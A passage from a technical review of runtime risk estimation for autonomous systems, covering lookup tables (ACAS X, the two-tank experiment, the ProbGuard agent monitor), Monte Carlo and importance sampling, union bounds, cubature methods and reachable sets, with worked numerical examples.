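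The other assumption is that the model is conservative. This holds by construction for motion and control, because the model includes every transition the real system could make. Cleaveland and colleagues cannot prove it for perception, because nobody can list how a neural network will respond to every possible image. Engineers instead estimate the network's error rates from simulations, and these rates describe its average behaviour rather than its worst.

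Adding a safety margin to the error rates doesn't solve this, because it is often unclear which errors are dangerous. For example, a water tank may need to be kept from both running dry and overflowing. If the sensor reads too high, the controller may not add water in time and the tank runs dry, while a reading that is too low may make the controller add too much. Making high readings more frequent in the model therefore raises the estimated risk of running dry but lowers the estimated risk of overflow. For this reason, Cleaveland and colleagues expect their models to be conservative on average, and test this by experiment.

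### The two-tank experiment

The test system has two simulated tanks, each with a capacity of 100 units and an outflow of 4.3 units per step. A single source can add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. A request for water starts when a tank's level falls below 10 and ends when the level reaches 90. The sensors are noisy and occasionally read "empty" or "full" regardless of the level.

With cells one unit wide, each tank has 101 possible levels. The controllers have five possible settings, so there are 101 × 101 × 5 = 51,005 starting states. Checking all of them took about 24 hours on a server with 80 CPUs, which ran 50 copies of the PRISM model checker at a time. Each check took roughly 85 seconds, which is far too long to do at runtime. A third tank would multiply the number of starting states by at least 101, so the same server would need more than three months.

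Cleaveland and colleagues then ran 500 trials of 50 steps each, and a tank ran dry or overflowed in 74 of them. They compared three ways of using the table: looking up the estimator's average level for each tank, weighting the entries by the full belief, and looking up the true state, which a real monitor would not have. The last column of the results gives the probability that a monitor reports a higher risk at a random moment before a failure than at a random safe moment, which would be 0.5 for a monitor that guessed.

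| Lookup uses | Calibration error | Overconfident part | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| Full belief | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

Using the full belief reduced the calibration error to about a sixth of its value with a point estimate. The Brier scores are much closer together because failures were rare. Only about 3% of the moments came within ten steps of a failure, so a monitor that always reported 3% would score about 0.03. None of the monitors was perfectly conservative, since each has an overconfident part above zero, but these amounts are small enough to support the assumption of a conservative model, at least for a system this simple. The estimator's own calibration error was also small, at 0.0066.

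Surprisingly, the full belief did about as well as the true state at ranking, and better on calibration. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the belief contains information about how well the estimator will perform in the near future. This is plausible, because the controller acts on the estimate, and a poor estimate now can lead to a bad decision a few steps later. If they are right, the report contains information about failure that the true state does not, and the theorem's technical assumption does not hold exactly.

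### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation engineers use the same idea on a much larger scale in ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. TCAS projects the paths of nearby aircraft and applies a long list of if-then rules, while ACAS X uses a numerical table. Both are accepted international standards, but TCAS was still the one regulators required in 2025, and Katz and colleagues expect it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives.

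ACAS X chooses an instruction for the pilot, such as "climb" or "descend", so its table stores an expected penalty for each possible instruction rather than a risk. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction carries a much smaller penalty than a collision, but enough to discourage needless alerts. Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of collision and allowing for random accelerations by the other aircraft and slow pilot responses.

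Reducing everything the instruction cannot influence to a single variable keeps the table small. The table for vertical manoeuvres covers the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, which replaces their positions on the map.

The lookup handles uncertainty the same way the water-tank monitor does. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how a filter in ACAS Xu, the version for drones, produces a set of weighted possible states. The system averages the stored costs over these states and picks the instruction with the lowest average cost. However, engineers compute the costs as if the system will know the exact state at every later step, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues include future sensor errors in their model.

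The chosen instruction is a poor indicator of collision risk. Issuing no instruction has the lowest stored cost both when no other aircraft is nearby and when one is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent a collision, so only the costs themselves distinguish the two situations.

These costs take up a lot of memory. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, work with the tables for horizontal manoeuvres. There is one table for each of the five possible previous instructions, and each covers

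10 × 12 × 12 × 41 × 39 × 39 ≈ 90 million states

and takes up 944 MB. The small onboard computers that Boniol and colleagues tested could not load them.

Their solution is to store only the best instruction for each state. They write each state as a string of 30 bits and build a diagram that tests one bit at a time. Where two branches lead to identical results, they keep only one. This works well because large regions of neighbouring states share the same instruction. The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and reproduce every instruction in the original tables exactly. On a desktop computer, an average lookup took 0.45 microseconds, compared with 123 for the full table.

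The diagrams do not contain the costs, so they do not show how dangerous a situation is. They also cannot handle several nearby aircraft at once, because ACAS X resolves such cases by comparing costs.

Neural networks can compress the tables further, to about 0.5 MB each, but they only approximate the originals. Boniol and colleagues compared five published networks with the original tables. The networks gave the right answer in 92% to 99% of the states that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that did. Since most states need no manoeuvre, a network can have high overall accuracy despite these errors.

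### Tables of causes

A table of positions and speeds becomes unmanageable on a busy street. Engineers can instead build a much smaller table from the things that cause accidents, such as heavy rain or a blurred camera. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this with bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers already use to analyse hazards. A bow-tie shows the threats on the left, the loss of control they can lead to in the middle, and the consequences on the right. Barriers along the way may stop the sequence.

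In their example of a self-driving car, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that steers the car and should slow it down in time. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and the second barrier, a radar-based emergency brake, may still prevent a collision. The rate of collisions is

(rate of the threat) × (probability that barrier 1 fails) × (probability that barrier 2 fails)

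added up over the threats. The monitor looks up each barrier's failure probability for the present conditions. In the simulations, the emergency brake worked 83% of the time in little or no rain, but only 6% of the time in the heaviest rain. Suppose a vehicle blocks the road once a minute and the first barrier fails 40% of the time. The estimated rate is then 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.07 collisions per minute in dry weather and 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.38 in heavy rain. If collisions occur at random at a rate λ, the probability of at least one in a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which gives about 6% and 31% for the next minute.

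Hartsell and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities from simulated scenes that contain only one kind of threat. If a barrier failed in k of n scenes under a condition, they use (k + 1)/(n + 2), which avoids probabilities of exactly zero or one when there are few scenes. They estimate the effect of each condition separately and multiply the effects. This requires far less data than testing every combination of blurred and blocked cameras, but it assumes the conditions act independently.

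They also assume that the barriers share no cause of failure other than the conditions in the model. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time. If mud on the front of the car can disable both, that rate may be as high as 10%.

The method was fairly accurate in 608 simulated scenes, with an average of 0.83 collisions per minute. The estimates explained the number of collisions better than a constant rate did, even though Hartsell and colleagues chose the constant with hindsight. They report that estimates above one collision per minute were too high. Below that, the line they fitted to the data shows that estimates were too low, with an estimate of 0.3 corresponding to about 0.41 observed collisions. This second error matters more for safety, since a usable car would always be in the low range.

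The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but it needs other software to detect blur, blocked lenses and unfamiliar scenes. With these detectors, each cycle of the car's software took 0.217 seconds instead of 0.024. The estimate also leaves out much of the immediate situation, so two cars in the same rain with the same camera faults get the same estimate, even if one is 50 m from a pedestrian and the other is 5 m away.

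A Bayesian network is a more flexible way to connect causes. It is a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) build one for the object detector of a self-parking car. They start from a fault tree, which breaks a hazard into the events that can cause it, and turn each event into a variable. If a failure requires two independent events, its probability is the product of theirs. If either event is enough, the failure's probability is one minus the probability that neither happens.

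At runtime, the car enters the current weather, lighting, road surface and speed, and the network updates the probability that the detector is working properly. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and engineers can refine them with data. The network can therefore include conditions too rare to measure, but the result depends on the experts' judgement until the data arrive.

*CUBICS* relies on observed performance instead. It divides driving conditions into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and counts successes and failures in each. In a test on photographs taken from cars, an object detector found 65% of the people both overall and on clear days, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With the same correction that Hartsell and colleagues use, the estimated detection rate in fog is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2) = 25%. If the car's sensors give a 70% probability of a clear day and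 a 30% probability of fog at dusk, the expected detection rate is 0.7 · 0.65 + 0.3 · 0.25 = 53%.

The system can also learn from an outcome even when it is unsure which situation it is in. If it gives one situation a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's. Misidentifying the situation distorts the estimates most where there is little data. In an experiment, moving even a few clear-day results into the foggy category noticeably raised the estimated performance in fog.

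### Learning the table from logs

For some systems, nobody can write down the possible transitions in advance. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers software agents that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks step by step. It describes each state of a household agent with a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and counts how often one combination follows another in the agent's logs. In one example, 184 steps began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, and the agent turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the model gives this transition a probability of 17%.

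The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. For each state, a model checker computes the probability that an agent starting there will stay safe. Doing this at every decision took 430 milliseconds. Looking up answers computed in advance took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and less than 50 for models with 32 states.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They tried stopping the agent when its probability of staying safe fell below a threshold. They also tried adding a warning to its instructions so that it could change its plan.

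| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all the unsafe runs, but mainly because it halted about 87% of all runs. Judging by the results without a monitor, more than half of the halted runs would have completed the task. The warning was a much better compromise between safety and task completion.

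The same method gave mixed results for a simulated self-driving car. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms in safe scenes and warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead, though it warned of one collision only 0.34 seconds ahead. It raised false alarms in 75% of the safe scenes with a threshold of 0.5, and in all of them with a threshold of 0.7.

These probabilities warrant caution, partly because each model came from only 30 logged runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Skurka and colleagues' interval models allow for this kind of uncertainty.

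More data would not correct a poor choice of states. A learned model averages over the situations that share a description, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues' model uses the worst one. If a learned table in the gap example stored one average risk for gaps 1 and 2, the entry would be about 0.12, given how often each gap occurs. This is only a third of the true risk at gap 1. A table with wide cells can therefore give a risk that is too high or too low, depending on how engineers fill it in.

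### Outdated and incomplete tables

A table describes the system as it was when engineers built the table. Worn brakes, a new camera or an update to the driving software can make every entry wrong. The logs in *ProbGuard* all date from before deployment, so a change to the agent's language model would have the same effect. A table is easy to replace, which Katz and colleagues count as an advantage of ACAS X over rules written into software. But recomputing it may take a day or more, and engineers first have to notice that it is out of date.

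Continuous updating helps only if new evidence can outweigh the old. *CUBICS* gives all observations equal weight. Suppose a detector found 900 of 1,000 pedestrians before a software update but finds only half of the pedestrians it encounters afterwards. After another 100 pedestrians, it has found 950 of 1,100 in total, and its estimated detection rate is still 86%. Giving recent observations more weight would correct the estimate sooner but would leave even less data for rare situations.

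Some situations have almost no data. The photographs used to test *CUBICS* included one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The correction for small samples gives an estimated detection rate of (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 33%, which comes almost entirely from the starting assumption of 50%. *CUBICS* therefore also reports the uncertainty of each estimate, which here is 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

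The most serious gap is a situation that nobody included, like the second vehicle behind the hangar in the previous section. Hartsell and colleagues partly address this with a neural network that compresses each camera image and then tries to reconstruct it. The network reconstructs images poorly when they are unlike its training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene, and the monitor lowers its estimate of how well the car's controller will work. The detector recognized abnormally bright images well, but it can't recognize a danger that looks normal on camera, such as a patch of ice on a dry road.

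## Sampling possible futures

A table covers only the situations that engineers described in advance. A simulator can start from whatever scene the sensors report, even one that nobody has seen before, as long as it has a model of how each car and pedestrian moves. A monitor can therefore estimate the risk by simulating many possible futures and counting how many end in failure. This method, Monte Carlo estimation, has four steps:

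1. Draw a state at random from the belief.
2. Simulate the system from that state to the horizon, drawing every random event with the probability it has in the model.
3. Record whether the rollout entered the unsafe set at any time.
4. Do this N times and divide the number of failures by N.

In the gap example with the usual belief, about 100 of 1,000 rollouts start at gap 1, 600 at gap 2 and 300 at gap 3. If 84 of the 1,000 rollouts reach contact, the estimated probability of contact is 0.084, close to the exact value of 0.0866.

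Another 1,000 rollouts would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures this variation. If p is the true risk,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

At gap 2, where the risk is 0.08, 1,000 rollouts give a standard error of 0.009. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

The number of variables does not appear in the formula, so a model with sixty variables needs no more rollouts than a model with six, although each rollout takes longer. A grid for sixty variables would be impossibly large. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) adds that sampling requires no simplifying assumptions, so only the fidelity of the simulation limits its accuracy. But the simulator needs a probability for every choice. If nobody knows how often the driver ahead brakes, engineers have to assume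 a figure, and the estimate is no longer a worst case.

### Rare failures

At gap 3, where the risk is 0.008, the standard error with 1,000 rollouts is 0.0028. This is smaller than at gap 2, but it is 35% of the risk. When failures are rare, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures in N rollouts. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the risk is one in a million, that takes 10⁸ rollouts, or nearly three hours at 10,000 rollouts per second.

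With too few rollouts, there may be no failures in the sample, which makes the estimated risk zero. At gap 3, this happens in 45% of batches of 100 rollouts. It is safer to report an upper bound on the risk. If each rollout fails with probability p, the chance of N safe rollouts in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 1,000 rollouts without a failure, the risk is therefore below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but this result cannot distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one in a million.

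Whether this matters depends on how the monitor's output is used. If a robot slows down only when the risk exceeds 5%, 1,000 rollouts are enough, because the standard error at that level is 0.7 percentage points.

### Recreating runs from a log

Investigators can use the same reasoning after an incident. Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, consider logs with noisy and missing records. Their tool simulates random runs, discards those that do not pass through every record, and checks whether the remaining runs were safe. If it finds an unsafe run, it reports the system as unsafe. Otherwise it stops after K safe runs, where

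K > −log(B + 1) / log(c)

Here c is the minimum fraction of matching runs that must be safe. The Bayes factor, B, is how many times better the evidence must fit a safe fraction above c than one below it. With c = 0.99 and B = 100,000, the tool needs 1,146 safe runs.

Ghosh and André call c the confidence, but a system can pass this test even if almost 1% of the runs that match its log are unsafe. An unsafe run is also weaker evidence than they suggest. It shows that the system could have failed in a way that fits the log, but the system may have followed a different run that fits equally well.

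More complete logs make the method slower. In a test on a model of a jet engine, 31% of simulated runs matched a log that covered about 3% of the time steps, and the check took 17 seconds. When the log covered 11% of the steps, only 2.7% of runs matched and the check took 226 seconds. A monitor avoids this slowdown by starting its rollouts from the current belief, which already incorporates past readings.

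### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. The simulator draws each rollout τ from a different distribution q, called the proposal, instead of the model's own distribution p. A failed rollout then counts as

w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ)

instead of 1, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, change only the random disturbances at each step, such as gusts or sensor errors. Everything else cancels, so the weight is the product, over all the steps, of each disturbance's probability in the model divided by its probability in the proposal.

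At gap 3, a rollout fails only if it loses a unit at all three steps. If the simulator raises the probability of each loss from 0.2 to 0.6, then 0.6³ = 21.6% of rollouts fail, and each failed rollout has a weight of (0.2/0.6)³ = 1/27. The average estimate is 0.216/27 = 0.008, which is the true probability of failure. With 1,000 rollouts, the relative error falls from 35% to 6%. Plain sampling would need about 34,000 rollouts to reach the same error.

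From gap 3, it would be even better to make the gap shrink every time. Every rollout would then fail with a weight of 0.2³ = 0.008, so a single rollout would give the exact risk. But the same proposal would give very poor estimates at gap 2. The table shows estimates for gap 2, where the true risk is 0.08. In each row, the other two moves share the remaining probability in their original ratio.

| Probability of losing a unit in the simulation | Average estimate | Standard error, 1,000 rollouts |
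|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (plain sampling) | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 0.998 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 |

Half the risk at gap 2 comes from runs in which the gap stays the same once and shrinks twice. When the simulated probability of losing a unit is 0.998, 78% of batches of 100 rollouts contain no such runs, and the estimate is about 0.04. If one does occur, its weight of 16 raises the estimate to about 0.2. When the probability is 1, these runs never occur, so every estimate is exactly half the true risk, and the error is easy to miss because the standard error is zero.

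*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a 2026 paper on estimating how often language models produce harmful text, calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage can ruin an estimate even when the proposal produces many more failures than the original model. Reijsbergen notes in a thesis on highly reliable systems that a badly chosen distribution can even make the variance infinite.

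Delecki and colleagues tested several proposals on simulated systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each method had 50,000 samples per trial, so plain sampling would find only one to three failures on average. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true risk.

| Method | Pendulum | Car at a crossing | Aircraft avoiding another | F-16 avoiding the ground |
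|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Same proposal in every state | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Proposal from reinforcement learning | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| Neural network that adapts the proposal to the state | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The proposal from reinforcement learning did worse than plain sampling on three of the four systems. The pendulum could fall to the left or the right, but the proposal that did not depend on the state learned only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied little between trials, much like those in the last row of the gap example.

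The state-dependent network performed far better, though its accuracy on the pendulum may be hard to measure. Delecki and colleagues estimated the true risk from 10 million plain rollouts, which would contain only about 200 pendulum failures, so the reference value itself has an error of about 7%. Training the network takes many simulations, so the method is better suited to testing before deployment than to a monitor that must estimate risk in a fraction of a second.

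Schmerling and Pavone designed their method for use during operation. It first finds the likeliest ways for an aircraft to hit an obstacle on its planned path, such as a wing strike at a particular moment. It then builds a proposal that mixes nine distributions, each aimed at one of these collisions, with the original distribution, and adjusts the mixture as results come in. The original distribution is included to cover any kind of collision the search missed. If it supplies at least 10% of the samples, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the damage from a bad proposal. In the gap example, this would reduce the standard error in the 0.998 row from 0.025 to 0.016, which is still worse than plain sampling.

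In the test, the aircraft had a collision risk of about 0.4% on a 13-second path. With 1,000 samples, the standard error was 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.209 for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 24 times as many samples to reach the same precision. A usable estimate took fewer than 500 samples and about 2 seconds on one processor core. This is fast enough to check a plan before following it, but too slow for a car that has half a second to react.

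### Splitting

Splitting copies the rollouts that come closest to failure, without changing the probabilities. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a version called subset simulation, in which each event contains the next and the last one is the failure.

From gap 3, a vehicle has to pass through gaps 2 and 1 before contact. Simulate 1,000 runs for one step, and about 200 reach gap 2. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, simulate another step, and about 200 reach gap 1. After one more round of copying, about 200 reach contact. The estimate is

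0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

This takes 3,000 simulated steps, the same as 1,000 full rollouts, but the relative error is about 11% instead of 35%.

Splitting works only if engineers can tell which runs are getting closer to failure. The gap is a good guide when the danger builds slowly, but it is useless when a child may run out from behind a parked van, because the car may look safe until the last step.

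### Sharing samples between plans

A robot choosing a path needs a risk estimate for every path it considers. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that generates 400 random variations of its current plan, scores them, and combines them into a new plan, giving the best ones the most weight. Each variation has 20 steps of 0.2 seconds, so the planner needs 8,000 collision probabilities in each control cycle. Estimating each probability from 1,000 samples would take 8 million samples every 200 milliseconds.

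The 400 paths stay close together, so they can share samples. For each step, the planner scatters 20,000 random points over a rectangle that contains all 400 positions and computes the predicted density of pedestrians at each point once. For each path, it then averages the densities inside the circle where the robot would touch a pedestrian and multiplies by the circle's area to get the collision probability. For example, a circle with a radius of 0.6 m has an area of 1.13 m². If the average density inside it is 0.04 pedestrians per square metre, the collision probability is about 4.5%. Sharing samples reduces the number of points for the whole horizon from 8 million to 400,000.

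In simulations of a corridor with 12 pedestrians, the robot reached the end without a collision in 98% of runs. The rate was only 43% when the same planner used a single predicted path for each pedestrian. The calculation took 114 milliseconds, well within the cycle. Compared with an analytical solution, the risk estimated from the shared samples was wrongly below the permitted limit less than 2% of the time.

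Trevisan and colleagues treat the robot's own position as known. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, drop this assumption by weighting each point by the probability that the robot will cover it. Updating the uncertainty separately for every path would take too long, so they calculate it once per cycle along the previous plan and reuse it for all paths. The result still depends on a realistic estimate of the position uncertainty.

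### Adding up the risk of each step

Trevisan and colleagues limit the collision probability to 5% at each step, rather than over the whole path. If all 20 steps were at the limit, the total risk could range from 5%, if the same possible futures led to a collision at every step, to 100%, if different futures did at each step.

A common shortcut is to add the probabilities of failure at each step. By Boole's inequality (the union bound), the probability that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The sum is usually too high, because a future in which two cars overlap for several steps is counted several times. Another shortcut is to treat the steps as independent and multiply the probabilities of being safe at each one.

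In the gap example, the risks to add for gap 1 are 0.2 over one step, 0.3 over two steps and 0.362 over three. The table compares the exact three-step risk with both shortcuts.

| Method | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact risk | 0.362 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Sum over the steps | 0.862 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Steps treated as independent | 0.643 | 0.117 | 0.008 |

With a fourth step, the sum for gap 1 would be 1.27, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Adding up the probabilities of failing for the first time at each step gives the right answer, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.062 = 0.362. But to calculate them, the monitor needs a record of which futures have already failed, and the separate probabilities for each step do not contain this information.

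More frequent checks make the error worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two cars will overlap for a full second. Adding up the probabilities from ten checks in that second gives 1, and from a hundred checks gives 10. Schmerling and Pavone attribute this result to *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) and note that both shortcuts can be wrong by large multiples. A rollout avoids the problem because it counts as one failure however long the overlap lasts.

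The sum is still useful because the total risk can't exceed it, however the steps depend on one another. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to divide a total risk budget among separate constraints. A robot with a budget of 5% over 20 steps could allow 0.25% at each step. This would keep its total risk at or below 5%, but the robot might reject many paths that are safe enough.

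### Replacing samples with numerical integration

If the monitor has a formula for the distribution of another car's position, it can calculate the probability of a collision at one moment as an integral. Gauss–Legendre integration evaluates the formula at a few chosen points and adds the results with fixed weights. For example, the probability that a normally distributed error is within one standard deviation is 0.6827. Three points, at 0 and ±0.775 standard deviations, give 0.6830, which is off by 0.0003. Plain sampling would need more than two million draws to get a standard error of that size.

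The advantage disappears as the number of uncertain variables grows. With 12 points for each variable, a two-dimensional position on the road takes 12² = 144 points, but six variables would take about 3 million.

Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, apply the method to a racing car that is overtaking an opponent. The car's own path is fixed, and the opponent's position at each moment has a known distribution. The calculation has two stages:

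1. At each of 24 moments, find the probability that each of the opponent's four corners and its centre is inside the overtaking car's outline. Treat these five events as independent and combine them into a collision probability P(t).
2. Convert P(t) into a collision rate λ(t) = P(t) / (1 − P(t)). The total risk is 1 − exp(−∫ λ(t) dt).

The test data were 446 overtakes on five tracks in a Formula One video game, each with a horizon of 6 seconds. Weiss and Behl used the opponent's recorded path as the average prediction, with a standard deviation that grew from 0.1 m to 1 m. To calculate the reference risk, they sampled 2,000 possible paths for each overtake and checked each at 128 moments. The error in the table is the average absolute difference from this reference.

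| Method | Average error | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and Behl's two stages | 0.065 | 1 |
| The same, with sampling in stage 1 | 0.058 | 8 |
| Particles, summed over time | 0.135 | 1.2 |
| Risk density | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| Discounted sum over time | 0.398 | 0.5 |
| Steps treated as independent | 0.450 | 0.4 |
| Cars as circles, highest risk at any moment | 0.477 | 0.6 |
| Reference sampling | – | 55.2 |

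The new method runs 1,000 times a second. Its error is 77% lower on average than the five competing methods' and 52% lower than the best one's. Some of the competing methods are poorly suited to racing because they represent each car as a circle. A circle that encloses a car 5.2 m long and 2 m wide is 5.6 m across, so two cars side by side appear to collide even with a metre between them.

The independence assumption in stage 1 is wrong, because the corners of a car move together. Suppose two identical cars point the same way, and the opponent's centre is equally likely to be at any position where the cars overlap. A collision is certain, but each of the five points has only a 25% chance of being inside the other car, so the formula gives 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%. In other cases, the formula can overstate the risk by counting the same overlap through both a corner and the centre.

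The bigger problem is in stage 2, which uses a Poisson process and so treats collisions in separate periods as independent. But an opponent who is half a metre further left than expected will probably still be there a moment later. Suppose the opponent holds a steady but uncertain position alongside for 6 seconds, with a 10% chance that the cars overlap throughout. The total risk is 10%, but the formula gives λ = 0.11 and a total risk of 49%.

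The estimated risk even depends on the unit of time, because the method treats P(t)/(1 − P(t)), a ratio of probabilities, as a rate per second. With time in tenths of a second, the same formula would give a risk of more than 99%. The good results show that seconds happen to suit these brief overtakes, but one lorry passing another on a motorway could need a different conversion. In the experiment with sampling in stage 1, replacing the approximation of the cars' shapes lowered the average error only from 0.065 to 0.058. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from stage 2, which also suggests that time is the main difficulty.

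For several opponents, Weiss and Behl propose adding up each opponent's collision rate, which assumes that the opponents move independently. They did not test this. The assumption is doubtful in a race, where one car's swerve often forces another to swerve too.

### Weighting collisions by severity

A planner may need to distinguish a scraped bumper from a crash into the driver's door. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision. If a car has a 1% chance of a collision with severity 50 and a 5% chance of one with severity 5, its risk is 0.01 × 50 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.75.

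The method covers each car with two or three overlapping circles. Each pair of circles, such as the front of one car and the middle of the other, has its own severity, which depends on the cars' masses and speeds and on a weight the designers choose. The circles enclose the whole car, so the method counts some near misses as collisions but does not understate the collision probability, provided the predicted distribution is right. It can understate the severity, because when several pairs of circles overlap, it averages their severities, and the average can be lower than the worst of them.

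| Circles per car | Set-up (s) | Severity-weighted risk (ms) | Collision probability alone (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.430 | 0.422 |

These times were measured on a laptop for one pair of cars at one moment. Including severity adds less than a hundredth of a millisecond. With two circles, the 8,000 estimates in the crowd planner's control cycle would still take about 2 seconds if the laptop computed them one after another. The method suits planners that improve a single path and need far fewer estimates.

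Such planners also benefit from repeatable risk estimates. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025), which introduced the underlying circle method, describes eight simulated overtakes in which the uncertainty was identical and the planner used risk estimates from sampling. In four of them, the planner at some point failed to find a path that met its constraints. The circle method gives the same result for the same inputs, and with three circles it was more than twenty times faster than sampling with 10,000 draws.

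In simulated side impacts, the peak risk was about 75% higher for a collision at the driver's door than for one near the rear. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose the weights that produce this difference, so it is not evidence that the scores match real injuries. A single severity-weighted score also hides how likely a collision is. A 10% chance of a scrape with severity 5 and a 0.5% chance of a crash with severity 100 both give a risk of 0.5, although a passenger is unlikely to consider them equivalent.

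## Bounding futures with reachable sets and barrier functions

To sample futures, engineers have to assume how often the driver ahead brakes. Finding out how hard a car can brake is much easier. From limits like this, engineers can work out the reachable set, which is every state the system could be in at a later time, without estimating how likely each one is. If the reachable set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, failure is impossible as long as the limits hold.

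In the gap example, the gap changes by at most one unit per step. A gap of 4 must be between 1 and 7 after three steps, so the monitor can certify that there will be no contact within those steps. A gap of 3 may end up anywhere from 0 to 6, so the monitor cannot certify it, although the risk is only 0.008. The monitor gives the same result for a gap of 1, where the risk is 0.362.

### Forward sets and backward tubes

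The calculation of a forward reachable set starts from the present state and runs forward in time. Engineers mostly use these sets to find where other road users could be, so that a vehicle can plan a path around those places.

A calculation can also run backward from failure. The resulting backward reachable tube contains every state from which the worst disturbance can force failure within the horizon, whatever the controller does. From any state outside the tube, the controller can keep the system safe for the whole horizon.

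Suppose the following vehicle in the gap example can brake, the brakes take one step to work, and the gap cannot shrink after that. The tube then contains gaps 0 and 1, because a gap of 1 may close during the delay. Gap 2 is outside the tube because the vehicle can keep the gap from closing by braking immediately, even though it has an 8% risk there if it keeps to its current plan. If it waits one step, the gap may shrink to 1, and braking may then be too late.

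### Time to collision and safe distances

Some worst-case checks need only a formula. Time to collision takes even less computation, but it doesn't cover the worst case. For two cars in a lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff class it among measures that predict a single behaviour for each road user. If two cars are 5 m apart and both travel at 15 m/s, the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² half a second later, they collide about 1.3 seconds after the front car starts to brake.

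Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, allows for that braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a safe distance as one at which the rear car will not hit the front car, however hard the front car brakes within a stated limit. The rear car may even be accelerating until it responds. The minimum distance is

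d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

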